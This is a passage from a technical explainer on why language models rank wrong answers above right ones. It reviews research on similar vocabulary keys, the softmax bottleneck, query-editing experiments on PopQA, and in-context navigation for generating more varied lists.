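Real models use vectors with more entries than those in the example, which gives a query more ways to separate similar keys. Llama 3 8B, the main model in the paper, uses vectors with 4,096 entries. Suppose each key in the example had a third entry, equal to 0.2 for "Q" and 0 for the others. The query (4, 2, −5) would then give "P" and "Rac" logits of 4 and "Q" a logit of 3. Similar keys therefore make this kind of error easy but not inevitable. To avoid it, the model has to learn a query that uses the small difference between the keys, and a smaller difference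 requires a larger query component in that direction.

The example also exaggerates how close a query is to the winning key, giving them a cosine of 0.97. In the paper's plots for Llama 3 8B, the average cosine between a query and its ten top-ranked keys is below 0.2. Even these keys are nearly perpendicular to the query, and they are close to it only compared with the other keys.

### Older theories of the output layer

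Researchers had known for years that fixed keys limit what a model can output. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) considered a table of logits with one row for each context and one column for each token. If queries and keys have d entries, the table has rank at most d, so every row is a combination of the same d rows. At the time, d was usually a few hundred, while a vocabulary could have around 100,000 tokens. If the true log-probabilities of language need a much higher rank, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some contexts, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

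*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) studied the arrangement of the keys instead of the number of dimensions. It proved that if a word's key lies inside the convex hull, the shape formed by the outermost keys, some other word always has a higher logit. A model could then never be confident of that word, even if it were as predictable as "America" after "the United States of". The effect weakened as models grew. Among the words the researchers classified as interior, the 500 with the highest maximum probabilities averaged 0.4% in a model with 50 dimensions and 40% in one with 200.

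Stolen probability keeps the probability of some right answers low, whereas Peng and colleagues describe wrong answers that become more likely. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) is a closer forerunner of their work. It showed that a single query cannot be close to the keys of all the plausible next words at once if the keys of other words lie between them, as the key for "Q" lies between those for "P" and "Rac".

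*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "woman" and "man", whose keys form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, the logits of "king" and "woman" always add up to the same total as those of "queen" and "man". When either "king" or "woman" would fit the context, the model therefore can't rank both of them above both "queen" and "man".

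Newer results suggest that the bottleneck matters less for the answers a model is most likely to give. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) derived bounds showing that even a random set of keys lets a model give accurate probabilities to fairly many top tokens. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) proved that, with suitable keys, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice. But the theory does not imply that a large model must rank "Q" above "Rac", so only measurements on trained models can show whether similar keys lead to such errors.

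### The cluster test

Peng and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 prompts of the form "Please show me some scientists". The prompts covered 12 categories (including scientists, diseases and sports leagues) and four narrower versions of each, such as computer scientists. For each prompt, they took the 100 most probable first tokens of an answer. They had the model complete each answer greedily, always adding the most probable next token, and then asked GPT-4o whether the answer belonged to the category.

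They also sorted the model's vocabulary keys into 1,024 clusters using k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. One cluster held the capital letters, another numbers, and another words of praise such as "beautiful" and "excellent". Some had no clear theme beyond spelling, such as one with "lunch", "lens", "lip" and "laptop". Because the clusters depend only on the keys, they are the same for every question, so the test does more than restate which tokens scored well.

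The top few tokens were usually accurate, so the researchers looked at tokens ranked 11 to 100. They split these into tokens that shared a cluster with at least one of the top ten and tokens that did not. The two groups were of similar size.

Same-cluster tokens led to correct answers less often in all 12 categories. The gap ranged from 2.6 percentage points for TV channels (60.3% versus 63.0%) to 22.6 points for astronomical objects (49.2% versus 71.8%), and was under 7 points in nine categories. However, same-cluster tokens had a higher average rank in every category, by between 1 and 11 places.

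The higher rank is unsurprising, since similar keys tend to produce similar logits. The important result is that the group with the higher rank was less accurate, even though one would expect a model to rank better answers higher.

Each category contributed only 450 tokens in this range, from five prompts with 90 tokens each. Even if every token were independent evidence, a gap of less than about eight points in a single category could easily be chance. The agreement across all 12 categories is more convincing, because a fair coin lands heads 12 times in a row only about once in 4,000 tries.

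The researchers repeated the test with five sampled completions for each first token, with a new set of clusters, and with two other models. The averages in the table give each category equal weight.

| Version of the test | Categories where same-cluster tokens were less accurate | Average gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 3 8B | 12 of 12 | 7.7 points | 2.6 to 22.6 |
| Sampled completions | 12 of 12 | 13.5 points | 5.3 to 22.5 |
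| New clusters | 11 of 12 | 8.6 points | −1.3 to 23.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12 of 12 | 19.6 points | 4.8 to 32.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 10 of 12 | 5.3 points | −5.2 to 18.2 |

The gap was wider with sampled completions, so greedy decoding did not create it. The gap was also much wider in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one. The evidence from OLMo, which uses a different vocabulary, is weaker. Its same-cluster tokens were more accurate for cities and restaurants, and the two groups were within about a point of each other for landmarks, countries and companies. For six categories, the paper lists the same group sizes for OLMo as for the new clusters of Llama 3 8B, which is probably a copying error.

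GPT-4o's grading mistakes are unlikely to explain the overall pattern. It was right on 92.7% of an existing dataset, and the researchers agreed with 94.7% of the 600 judgements they checked by hand. If it made mistakes at the same 5% rate on right and wrong answers in both groups, the measured gap would be a tenth smaller than the true one. But in several categories the gap is no larger than the error rate, so mistakes that were more common in one group could matter there.

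In a further test, the researchers asked for words beginning with a given letter and checked the first character of each answer, so they needed no grader. Same-cluster tokens were less accurate for every letter except "W" and "X". But this task favours the hypothesis, because if the prompt is for words beginning with "P" and the token "P" is in the top ten, the other capital letters in its cluster are wrong by definition.

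### Other explanations for the gap

The cluster test shows that key similarity accompanies errors, but the form of the tokens could produce both, since clusters group tokens partly by form. If the top ten include single capital letters, the same-cluster group will contain many other single letters, and these may be poor beginnings for reasons unrelated to their keys. "Q", for example, leaves the model almost the whole name to produce, while "Rac" leaves it only a few names to choose from, including raccoon. A fairer test would compare tokens of the same length and type, some with keys close to a top token's key and some with keys far from it.

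The query may also favour capital letters because the prompts end with an opening quotation mark, which is likely to be followed by a name, and names usually begin with a capital. "Q" could then rank high even if "P" were a bad answer. The hypothesis makes the more specific prediction that a question that raises "P" should also raise "Q". One could test this by comparing otherwise similar prompts, only some of which have a good answer beginning with "P".

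The clustering method adds some uncertainty. Peng and colleagues chose k-means because they expected clusters of equal size, but the algorithm does not guarantee this. A large cluster is more likely to include one of the top ten tokens, so a token's group could depend partly on the size of its cluster.

The cluster test also covers only the first token of each answer, and it looks at tokens ranked 11th to 100th, which rarely become the answer. A model that always outputs its most probable token would never choose one of them. They matter when someone samples many answers or asks for a long list. For a question with one answer, the selection margin matters more, and the test does not measure it.

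### Listing and reverse lookup

Asking a model for black and white animals resembles a reverse lookup, because the model has to get from a description to the things it describes. The question "Which bands played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" has the same form. If the model's tokenizer splits "Oasis" into the tokens "O" and "asis", the right answer begins with a capital-letter token. A query that favours "O" could then also favour the first letters of other bands' names.

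But Peng and colleagues did not test reversed facts. They did not control whether the training texts put the animal or the description first, and they did not ask the matching forward question, such as what colour a raccoon is. Many texts introduce a category and then list its members, so a model could answer these prompts by following the order in its training data.

The hypothesis also assumes that the model has retrieved something useful, which it apparently had not when Berglund and colleagues tested it on reversed celebrity facts. Similar keys could better explain errors in which the model gives the right token a fairly high logit but gives some wrong tokens a higher one.

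### How fine-tuning raises similar tokens

Peng and colleagues argue that training can strengthen the effect because it changes the queries much more than the keys. They found that almost every key in Llama 3 8B had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The cosine similarities between different tokens also hardly changed. The two versions of the model behave quite differently, so post-training must have worked mainly by changing how the model turns a prompt into a query.

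The researchers then fine-tuned the model on correct first tokens from its own top ten and measured the probabilities of other tokens after each step. The combined probability of tokens in the same cluster as the trained token rose by about one percentage point on average, while that of the correct tokens fell by about the same amount.

The three-key example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training rewards "P" and can change only the query. Gradient descent then moves the query toward the key of "P" and away from the average key, in which each key counts in proportion to its token's probability:

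new query = old query + step size × (key of "P" − average key)

The average key is (0.904, 0.191), so a step of size 1 moves the query from (4, 1) to about (4.096, 0.809).

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| P | 42.5% | 44.4% |
| Q | 38.4% | 39.2% |
| Rac | 19.1% | 16.5% |

Training on one correct answer, "P", makes the wrong answer, "Q", more likely and the other correct answer, "Rac", less likely. If training could adjust each logit separately, the same step would lower both "Q" and "Rac". But it can raise "P" only by moving a query that "P" and "Q" share, which also raises "Q".

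Godey and Artzi measured this kind of loss in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Training calculates how each logit should change, and this signal has to pass back through the vocabulary keys to reach the rest of the model. They found that 95 to 99% of the signal's size disappeared on the way.

To see whether this affects learning, they invented a language in which every text repeats a single token. A transformer with 576 dimensions can represent this language perfectly with a vocabulary of any size. The model learned the language when the vocabulary was small, but with the largest vocabulary, 131,072 tokens, it did not learn the language properly at any learning rate they tried. They also trained two-billion-parameter models that differed only in the effective width of the output layer. The widest model needed 700 million tokens of text to reach the result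 that the narrowest reached after about 11 billion.

These experiments varied the vocabulary size and the number of dimensions, not the similarity of particular keys, but they help explain why a trained model might fail to separate tokens even when it has enough dimensions to do so.

The fine-tuning test of Peng and colleagues is harder to interpret than the example. Probabilities add up to one, so raising one token's probability must lower the combined probability of the others, and the other correct tokens should lose some of theirs. The rise among same-cluster tokens is more informative, but the paper does not make clear whether that group excludes the trained token, whose probability should rise. A comparison with wrong tokens from other clusters would also have helped, because the hypothesis predicts that they gain less than wrong tokens from the same cluster.

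### Later work on similar output tokens

No independent group appears to have repeated the cluster test. The closest later work concerns subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. In the 2025 blog post *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues suggested that unrelated tokens such as "owl" and "087" become entangled in the output layer, so raising the probability of one also raises the other's. When they told Qwen 2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, its preference for "cat" as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%.

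Zur and colleagues attributed entanglement to the softmax bottleneck, but they found their pairs from the model's output probabilities rather than by comparing keys. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, compared the keys of 18 animals with those of 1,110 number tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between an animal's key and a number's key correlated on average at only 0.19 with the animal's score when the prompt praised that number. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the correlation was 0.11.

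This decline contrasts with the cluster test, where the accuracy gap was wider in the larger model. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In Velmurugan's experiment, a number in the prompt influences the answer through every layer of the model, and similarity between output keys is only one possible route. The cluster test compares tokens that compete for the same position. Still, the weak correlations show that one can't infer from the keys alone which tokens will affect each other.

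Similar keys may not be essential to subliminal learning either. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that subliminal learning depends on a small set of tokens at which models with different preferences would make different predictions, and that it does not need entanglement across the vocabulary.

The best causal evidence comes from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026). Madl trained one model on another's outputs while leaving a chosen token out of the training signal. The logits of other tokens rose more if their keys were more similar to the chosen token's key (a rank correlation of 0.44). The chosen token also became more likely, but the increase almost disappeared when Madl removed the overlap between its key and its neighbours' keys. Removing the key's overlap with random directions made no difference.

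Similar keys can therefore spread probability between tokens during training, which supports Peng and colleagues' interpretation of their fine-tuning test. Madl did not study wrong answers to factual questions, but the same kind of edit could be used to test them. A researcher could remove the overlap between the keys of "Q" and "P" and check whether "Q" falls in the ranking when the prompt asks for black and white animals.

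## Why the wrong answer wins at the final step

A wrong token can win because its logit is high or because the right token's logit is low. Crowded vocabulary keys would help explain the first case, but the second may only mean that the model retrieved too little of the fact. In the revised version of *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these cases by editing the final query. Strengthening the right answer corrected the first token in most failures, while weakening the wrong answer corrected it in few.

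### What happens to a competitor when the answer gains support

Let q be the final query, a the vocabulary key of the correct token, and b the key of its strongest competitor. The selection margin is the difference between their logits:

margin = q·a − q·b

The model ranks the correct token first only if the margin is positive. Each logit is the length of the key times the projection of q on the key's direction, which measures how far q extends in that direction:

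q·a = |a| × p, where p = q·a / |a|

The revised paper's term for the projection p is the answer's support. Their main edit adds just enough of the answer's direction to q to bring p up to a target T:

new q = q + (T − p) × a/|a|

The correct token's logit becomes |a| × T. The competitor's logit also changes, by an amount that depends on the dot product of its key with the answer's direction:

change in the competitor's logit = (T − p) × (b·a)/|a| = (T − p) × |b| × cos(a, b)

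The edit raises the competitor's logit along with the answer's if the two keys are similar, but leaves the competitor's logit unchanged if they are perpendicular.

Suppose both keys have length 1, the correct token has a logit of 3, the competitor has a logit of 5, and the target is 8.

| Cosine between the keys | Correct token after the edit | Competitor after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
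| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9.5 |

If the keys have equal length, the answer overtakes a competitor only when its score rises by more than its deficit divided by (1 − the cosine between their keys). A deficit of 2 therefore requires an increase of more than 2 if the keys are perpendicular, but more than 20 if their cosine is 0.9.

Whether a competitor will stay ahead can be calculated before making the edit. Its excess, written in logits, is its new logit minus the answer's new logit:

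excess = q·b + (T − p) × |b| × cos(a, b) − |a| × T

If the excess is positive, the competitor still wins. A positive excess does not prove that the keys are similar, because the competitor may have started with a high logit. In the example, a perpendicular competitor with a logit of 9 would also stay ahead.

Demeter and colleagues use the term "stolen probability" for the most extreme arrangement, in which no query can rank a particular token first. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for such tokens and found them in 13 translation models but in none of the seven language models. The affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy. Factual errors in language models therefore need another explanation.

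### Answers that are readable but not chosen

For the revised paper, the researchers tested each model on 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about little-known subjects. Each prompt began with three solved examples. The eight main models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and answered 14 to 28% of the questions correctly. The researchers later repeated the study with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

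A failure was any case where the first token of the standard answer did not rank first among tokens containing a letter or digit. This definition is slightly too broad because it includes correct answers that use another name. The published counts imply that these made up about 2 to 5% of the failures in the main models.

To test whether the model had retrieved the answer earlier, the researchers tried to decode it from the middle layers in three ways. The logit lens compares a middle layer's vector directly with the vocabulary keys, as if that layer were the last. A tuned reader first applies a linear map, fitted on other questions, to predict the final vector. A trained probe learns to pick the correct token from a set of candidates. An answer counted as readable if its best score in these layers was higher than the best score of every decoy. The decoys were answers to other questions about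 the same relation.

The fact was readable in 23 to 42% of failures with the logit lens, 33 to 43% with the tuned reader, and 27 to 31% with the probe. A control probe trained on random labels still gave 10 to 15%, so some of the apparent readability has nothing to do with the fact. All three methods agreed on only 10 to 16% of failures. These results fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that models encode many facts they fail to recall, but which facts count as readable depends heavily on the method.

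The model seems to use the information that the logit lens reads. When the researchers removed the answer's direction from a middle layer in readable failures, the selection margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. They consider this result provisional for the main models because their code matched records by question text, and some questions occurred twice. The Qwen3 runs, which did not have this problem, showed a similar drop of 1.6 to 3.8 logits.

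### Weak support or a strong neighbour

For the main test, the researchers set the target T to the correct token's median support in the model's own successes. They also tried setting the competitor's projection to its median in successes. The table gives the range across the eight main models.

| Edit to the final query | Failures in which the correct first token then won |
|---|---|
| Set the answer's support to its typical level | 83–92% |
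| Set the competitor's support to its typical level | 3–8% |
| Both | 86–97% |
| Random change as large as the answer edit | 0–0.6% |

An earlier draft of this PopQA study concluded that raising the answer almost never helped Qwen 2.5 3B, but its code normalised the final vector twice. The distorted vector reproduced the model's own top token in only 16 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In the corrected study, which also used different prompts, raising the answer helped in 91% of Qwen 2.5 3B's failures. The claim that model families fail in different ways has been withdrawn.

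The size of the effect depends on the target. When the target was the lower quartile of support in successes instead of the median, the answer edit worked in 32% of failures for Llama 3.2 1B and in 64 to 82% for the other main models. In a quarter of successes, the correct answer had even less support than this and still won, so its competitors must have been weaker. Support therefore explains many outcomes, but not all of them.

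Raising the correct token is also the stronger edit, because it can move that token past every other token, while lowering the strongest competitor leaves the others in place. If the correct token ranks fiftieth, removing the top token moves it only to forty-ninth. Similar keys weaken the competitor edit further, because pushing the query away from the competitor's key also pushes it away from the answer's key.

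Other evidence suggests that the correct token often ranks far below the top one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* examined errors on three sets of English questions, counting only answers of two or more tokens. In 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and 59% of the 70B version's, no token that could begin the standard answer was among the candidates that together held 95% of the probability. In these cases, the correct answer was not a close second to a single similar answer.

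Most of these failures are therefore better described as weak support for the right answer than as a strong neighbour. But the edit does not identify the original cause. It uses the correct answer, which the model did not have, so it could also "recover" a fact that the model had never learned. The random control does not rule this out, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions barely changes any particular logit. A stricter comparison would raise a wrong answer of the same type to the same level. If that answer then won just as often, the high recovery rate would mainly reflect the size of the edit.

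Interference between stored facts earlier in the network could cause weak support. The experiment is therefore evidence against crowding among vocabulary keys as the usual explanation, but not against similarity causing errors earlier in the network.

### When the competitor stays ahead

In the main models, the original competitor had a positive excess in 7 to 16% of failures, and the answer edit failed in all of those cases. It was certain to fail because the output layer is linear, so the formula gives the edit's effect exactly. The useful finding is the frequency of positive excess, which was much higher in the smaller Qwen3 models.

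| Qwen3 model | Corrected by raising the answer | Original competitor still ahead | Corrected by both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.0% | 50.7% | 67.3% |
| 1.7B | 56.9% | 42.8% | 67.6% |
| 4B | 75.1% | 24.4% | 83.8% |
| 8B | 73.2% | 26.3% | 77.6% |
| 14B | 85.4% | 14.3% | 91.5% |

Size cannot be the only reason, because the competitor stayed ahead in just 16% of failures for Llama 3.2 1B. The target also differs between models. A model whose successes have fairly low support has a low target, which leaves more competitors ahead.

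Competitors may matter more when the model has retrieved the answer. In the PopQA study, the researchers paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. In all eight main models, the answer edit worked less often on the readable failures, by 7 to 16 percentage points. In Qwen3 4B, the competitor stayed ahead in 50% of the readable failures and 20% of the unreadable ones.

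Part of the reason is that readable answers already had more support in the Qwen3 models, so the edit boosted them less. Despite this support, they trailed their competitors by about as much as the unreadable answers did, which would suggest that their competitors were stronger. But the competitors' projections did not clearly differ, so the study does not establish why the gaps were similar. Key length might explain part of it, because a longer key gives a higher logit for the same projection.

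Strong competitors play a larger role under a different way of counting. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer, including different names for the same thing. In nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, these tokens together had at least 20% of the probability in 16 to 47% of errors, and the share of such errors rose with model size.

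In most of these cases, the model produced a correct first token and then continued with something else, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model had recalled Adam Smith. Only 3 to 10% of the total were errors in which the model gave a correct first token substantial probability but chose a different one.

Even in these errors, the competitor sometimes won because the model split the correct answer's probability among several tokens. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model divided about half of the probability among "Saint", "St" and "C", so "Mos", the start of "Moscow", won with 31%. This was common in small models and in base models, which have had no instruction tuning. In large instruction-tuned models, nearly all of the correct answer's probability was on one token, but the wrong token was more likely. The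 wrong token's average probability rose from 31% in the smallest Qwen model to 57% in the largest, while in base models it stayed near 30%.

A strong competitor better describes this small group of errors in large models. Yeom and colleagues selected cases where the right answer already had substantial support, so any token that beat it had to be strong. They did not show that the winning tokens had similar keys, and a token can be strong because the question itself suggests it, as a question about a Moscow cathedral suggests "Moscow".

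### A preference for common tokens

A wrong token may also have an advantage because it is common, regardless of the question. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that GPT-2 small adds a fixed vector to every final query, and that the dot product of this vector with each vocabulary key closely follows the word's frequency. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) also found a direction among the keys that reflects how likely a token is on average, and that models learn token frequencies very early in training.

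Frequency therefore explains some of the similarity between keys. When the first of these studies removed the frequency direction, the keys pointed in more varied directions. Two common tokens can have similar keys partly because both are common, so a test of the similarity hypothesis needs to compare competitors of equal frequency.

Models rely more on token frequency when they are uncertain. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the less certain Pythia 410M was, the closer its predictions came to the overall token frequencies in its training data. They also identified neurons in the last layer that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of these neurons lowered the logits of common tokens, which brought predictions closer to the training frequencies because the model tended to predict common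 tokens too often relative to their frequency.

A poorly supported fact might then lose to whichever plausible token is most common. In the PopQA study, Ruscio and Thompson tested this by averaging the final queries of all 500 prompts and splitting the margin into two parts. With m as the average query, they are

margin = m·(a − b) + (q − m)·(a − b)

The first part is a preference that does not depend on the question. It favoured the competitor in 67 to 82% of failures. Its average across failures was between −1.1 and −2.0 logits, which makes the competitor about three to eight times as likely relative to the correct answer. The logits that the average query gives to tokens correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at 0.50 to 0.57.

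Some of this advantage is a selection effect, because each part of a winning token's logit tends to be high. Frequency can influence which answer wins, but in a more direct test, removing the frequency direction from the final query corrected only 1.7 to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% for an equally large random change. In the Qwen3 models, it did no better than the random change.

Word frequency is also a poor predictor of which answer a model prefers in open choices. *The One-Word Census* (2026) pooled the one-word answers of 105 models in 96 categories. More common words tended to receive more answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the most common of the words given was the favourite answer in only 14 categories. If models had chosen in proportion to word frequency, the favourite's average share would have been 12% instead of 63%.

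### The same question in a different format

Vocabulary keys are fixed, so their similarity alone cannot explain why a model answers a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another. The PopQA study used such cases to find where the difference arises. It put each question into four formats, for example with "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:", and found 18 to 45 pairs per main model in which one format produced the right answer and the other did not.

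They then ran the failing prompt again, but about three-quarters of the way through the network, they replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from the successful prompt. The remaining layers ran normally. The correct first token won in 56 to 89% of cases, compared with 0 to 12% when the replacement came from a successful prompt for a different question.

The comparison shows that the transferred vector carries information about the particular fact, not just a general readiness to answer. It doesn't identify that information, and the successful vector may already contain the answer. In that case, the transfer supplies the answer much as the answer edit does.

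Replacing only the outputs of the late MLP layers worked in 50 to 90% of cases, compared with 0 to 10% in the different-question control. Replacing late attention outputs worked in 24 to 64%, but clearly beat the control in only two of the eight models. Replacing outputs from the middle of the network worked in 39 to 74%, so the middle layers also contribute support for the answer.

For these pairs, the failing format produced a query that gave the known answer too little advantage over competing tokens. Key similarity could still make some questions more sensitive to format, because a small change in the query can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly the same key. One could test this by checking whether answers that change with the format have competing tokens with more similar keys than answers that stay the same.

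### From the first token to the whole answer

Correcting the first token often did not correct the answer. In the PopQA study, applying the answer edit during generation led the main models to produce the right first token in 83 to 93% of failures, but a correct full answer in only 31 to 38%. The edit affected only the first step, so the model could continue with another name that began the same way. For example, if the first token of "Oasis" is "O", the model could still write "Orbital".

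*On the Tip of the Tongue* had somewhat more success by writing the correct first token into the response and letting the model continue. In 13 of 16 models, this corrected 40 to 50% of errors on answers of two or more tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer beginnings combined.

The first token of an answer can be a hint. Someone who hears that an Olympic host city begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the answer. Comparing the correct beginning with an equally likely wrong one accounts for this. On questions where the correct beginning was not among the model's main candidates, four models continued it more confidently than the equally likely wrong one in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about answers they rated as unlikely. They could rarely use it unaided, because they usually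 continued their own wrong beginning even more confidently.

The PopQA study covers one set of forward questions. In the reversal tests of Berglund and colleagues, the correct name apparently had no more support than other names. WikiProfile has direct and reverse questions about the same facts, so it would allow a comparison of the two directions in newer models. Measuring the answer's projection and the competitor's excess in both directions would show whether reverse questions fail because the answer has less support, because its competitors are stronger, or both.

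## Why answers repeat and how listing them changes the next one

A language model computes the same final query each time it receives the same prompt, so every token gets the same logit. A model that always outputs its most probable token will therefore repeat its answer, even if the answer is wrong.

Random sampling adds variety but does not change the probabilities. In the example with black and white animals, the query (4, 1) gave "P", "Q" and "Rac" probabilities of 42.5%, 38.4% and 19.1%. Two independent samples would begin with the same token 36% of the time, and five samples would miss "Rac" 35% of the time.

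Forbidding the first answer doesn't fix the ranking either. If the model may not use "P" but the query stays the same, the other two probabilities rise in proportion, to 67% for "Q" and 33% for "Rac". The wrong answer comes next. To put "Rac" first, the query itself has to move. At (1, 4) the logits are

P: 1×1 + 4×0 = 1

Q: 1×0.95 + 4×0.1 = 1.35

Rac: 1×0.6 + 4×0.8 = 3.8

"Rac" now has 87% of the probability. The query is as long as before but has turned by 62°. The keys of "P" and "Q" are so close together that turning away from one also means turning away from the other. Finding a good answer this way is easier in the example because it has only two dimensions, so turning away from "P" can lead straight to "Rac". In a space of thousands of dimensions, most directions away from "P" lead to no good answer.

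### In-context navigation

Peng and colleagues' method, in-context navigation (ICN), moves the query by changing the prompt. It puts earlier answers in the prompt and has the model give a different one. For example, a prompt asking for computer scientists might end with a numbered list that has Alan Turing and Charles Babbage as its first two entries and leaves the third blank. The aim is to steer the query away from explored keys, the vocabulary keys of tokens the model has already tried.

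To check whether the query moves, they took the ten most probable first tokens for each category prompt, completed each into an answer, added the answers to the prompt, and compared the new query with the original. As a baseline, they had GPT-4o reword the request. Rewording barely moved the query, and its cosine similarity to the original was close to 1. Listing the answers moved the query much further and lowered its average similarity to the ten explored keys more than rewording did.

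The lower similarity to explored keys follows partly from how logits are defined. A model that takes the list into account will give the listed answers low logits, and a low logit is a small dot product. The rewording result is more informative because it suggests that asking the same question in other words will often produce the same answer.

The full procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the final query and take the five highest-ranked first tokens that the model has not yet tried.
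2. Complete each token into an answer.
3. Add the five answers to the list in the prompt and start again, until ten queries have produced 50 answers.

The baseline takes the 50 highest-ranked first tokens from a single query. Neither method tries a first token twice, so avoiding repeats gives ICN no advantage. ICN can beat the baseline only if its new queries rank the untried tokens better. For scoring, the researchers removed the list before the model completed each answer, so the list could affect only the choice of first token.

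The researchers scored the results by average precision, which rewards correct answers that come early. The usual method is to calculate, at each correct answer, the share of answers so far that are correct, and then average these shares. If the first and third of three answers are correct, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 83%. The table shows how average precision varied when the researchers divided the same 50 attempts among different numbers of queries.

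| Queries × first tokens per query | Sports leagues | Astronomical objects | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 (baseline) | 73.8 | 76.0 | 69.5 |
| 2 × 25 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 71.4 |
| 5 × 10 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| 10 × 5 | 82.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| 25 × 2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 82.6 |
| 50 × 1 | 78.9 | 73.2 | 75.2 |

The condition in the last row is almost the same as asking the model for a list. It did worse than the baseline for astronomical objects, so moving the query more often does not always improve results.

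With ten queries and five tokens each, average precision rose in all 12 categories, with gains ranging from 1.9 points for creatures to 12.1 for food. Plain precision, the share of the 50 answers that were correct, rose in 11 categories but fell from 72.8% to 68.4% for astronomical objects, a loss of 11 correct answers out of 250 across five prompts. The drop may be chance, because precision in this category rose from 62.8% to 67.8% when the researchers sampled several completions for each first token. Sampling also shrank some gains, such as the improvement in precision for scientists, which fell from 14 points to 2.

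ICN helped most in Llama 3 70B, where average precision rose by 13 to 16 points in the three categories from the table, and least in OLMo 7B, where it rose by 2 to 8. The gap in the cluster test was also largest in Llama 3 70B and smallest in OLMo 7B. This fits the idea that ICN corrects errors caused by similar keys, but with three models the match could easily be a coincidence, and larger models may simply make better use of a list.

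The scores don't measure how many different answers each method found. GPT-4o judged only whether an answer belonged to the category, so duplicates counted as correct. In the paper's example for infectious diseases, the baseline produced tuberculosis twice and "TB" once, and gave COVID-19 under four names. ICN produced tuberculosis once and COVID-19 under two names. A model can repeat an answer without repeating its first token. The published scores may therefore understate how much ICN reduces repetition.

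ICN's benefits were smaller outside factual lists. The researchers had Llama 3 8B solve each maths problem four times and took the most common answer. Using ICN to find new openings for these solutions, instead of using the four most probable openings, raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 points on three benchmarks. ICN also made generated sentences slightly more varied.

The method depends on the quality of the listed answers. In a separate test, the researchers left the list in the prompt while the model completed its answers. Changes in average precision ranged from −7.9 to +5.5 points, and the researchers attribute the large drops to wrong answers in the list. They also expect ICN to work poorly in models that have not learned to follow instructions.

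### Does the gain come from removing key similarity?

ICN moves the query away from explored keys and gives the model more text to work with. Peng and colleagues' reranking baseline helps separate these two effects. It leaves the prompt and query alone and penalises tokens from crowded clusters by adding each token's rank within its cluster to its overall rank.

For example, suppose the first three tokens belong to one cluster and the next two to another. Their ranks within the clusters are 1, 2, 3, 1 and 2. Adding these to their original ranks gives 2, 4, 6, 5 and 7, so the fourth token moves ahead of the third.

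| Method | Average change in average precision, 12 categories |
|---|---|
| Rewording the request | −0.1 points |
| Reranking by cluster | +0.7 points |
| ICN | +6.8 points |

Reranking raised average precision in every category, which supports the claim that similar keys distort the ranking. But its gain was about a ninth of ICN's. For scientists, reranking raised average precision from 69.5% to 70.8%, while ICN reached 79.4%.

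Most of ICN's benefit may therefore come from the added context. A list of scientists could show the model what kind of answer to give, or help it recall related names, as facts about earlier kings of Nepal helped Gemini 2.5 Flash name the tenth. Both effects could happen even if similar keys did not cause the original errors.

Reranking is a weak intervention, though, so its small effect does not rule out a larger role for similarity. In the paper's main example, "Q" ranks fourth, behind three other capital letters, so its sum is 4 + 4 = 8. "Rac" ranks 42nd, so its sum is at least 43, even if it is the first token from its cluster. "Q" therefore stays far ahead of "Rac", although the penalty should correct this kind of error.

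A better test would keep the amount and kind of context the same across prompts. One prompt could list correct answers whose first tokens share a cluster with the strongest wrong candidates, and another could list equally well-known correct answers from distant clusters. If ICN works by moving the query away from crowded keys, the first list should lower the wrong candidates more. If it works by cueing the category, both lists should work about equally well.

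### How a model avoids repeating itself

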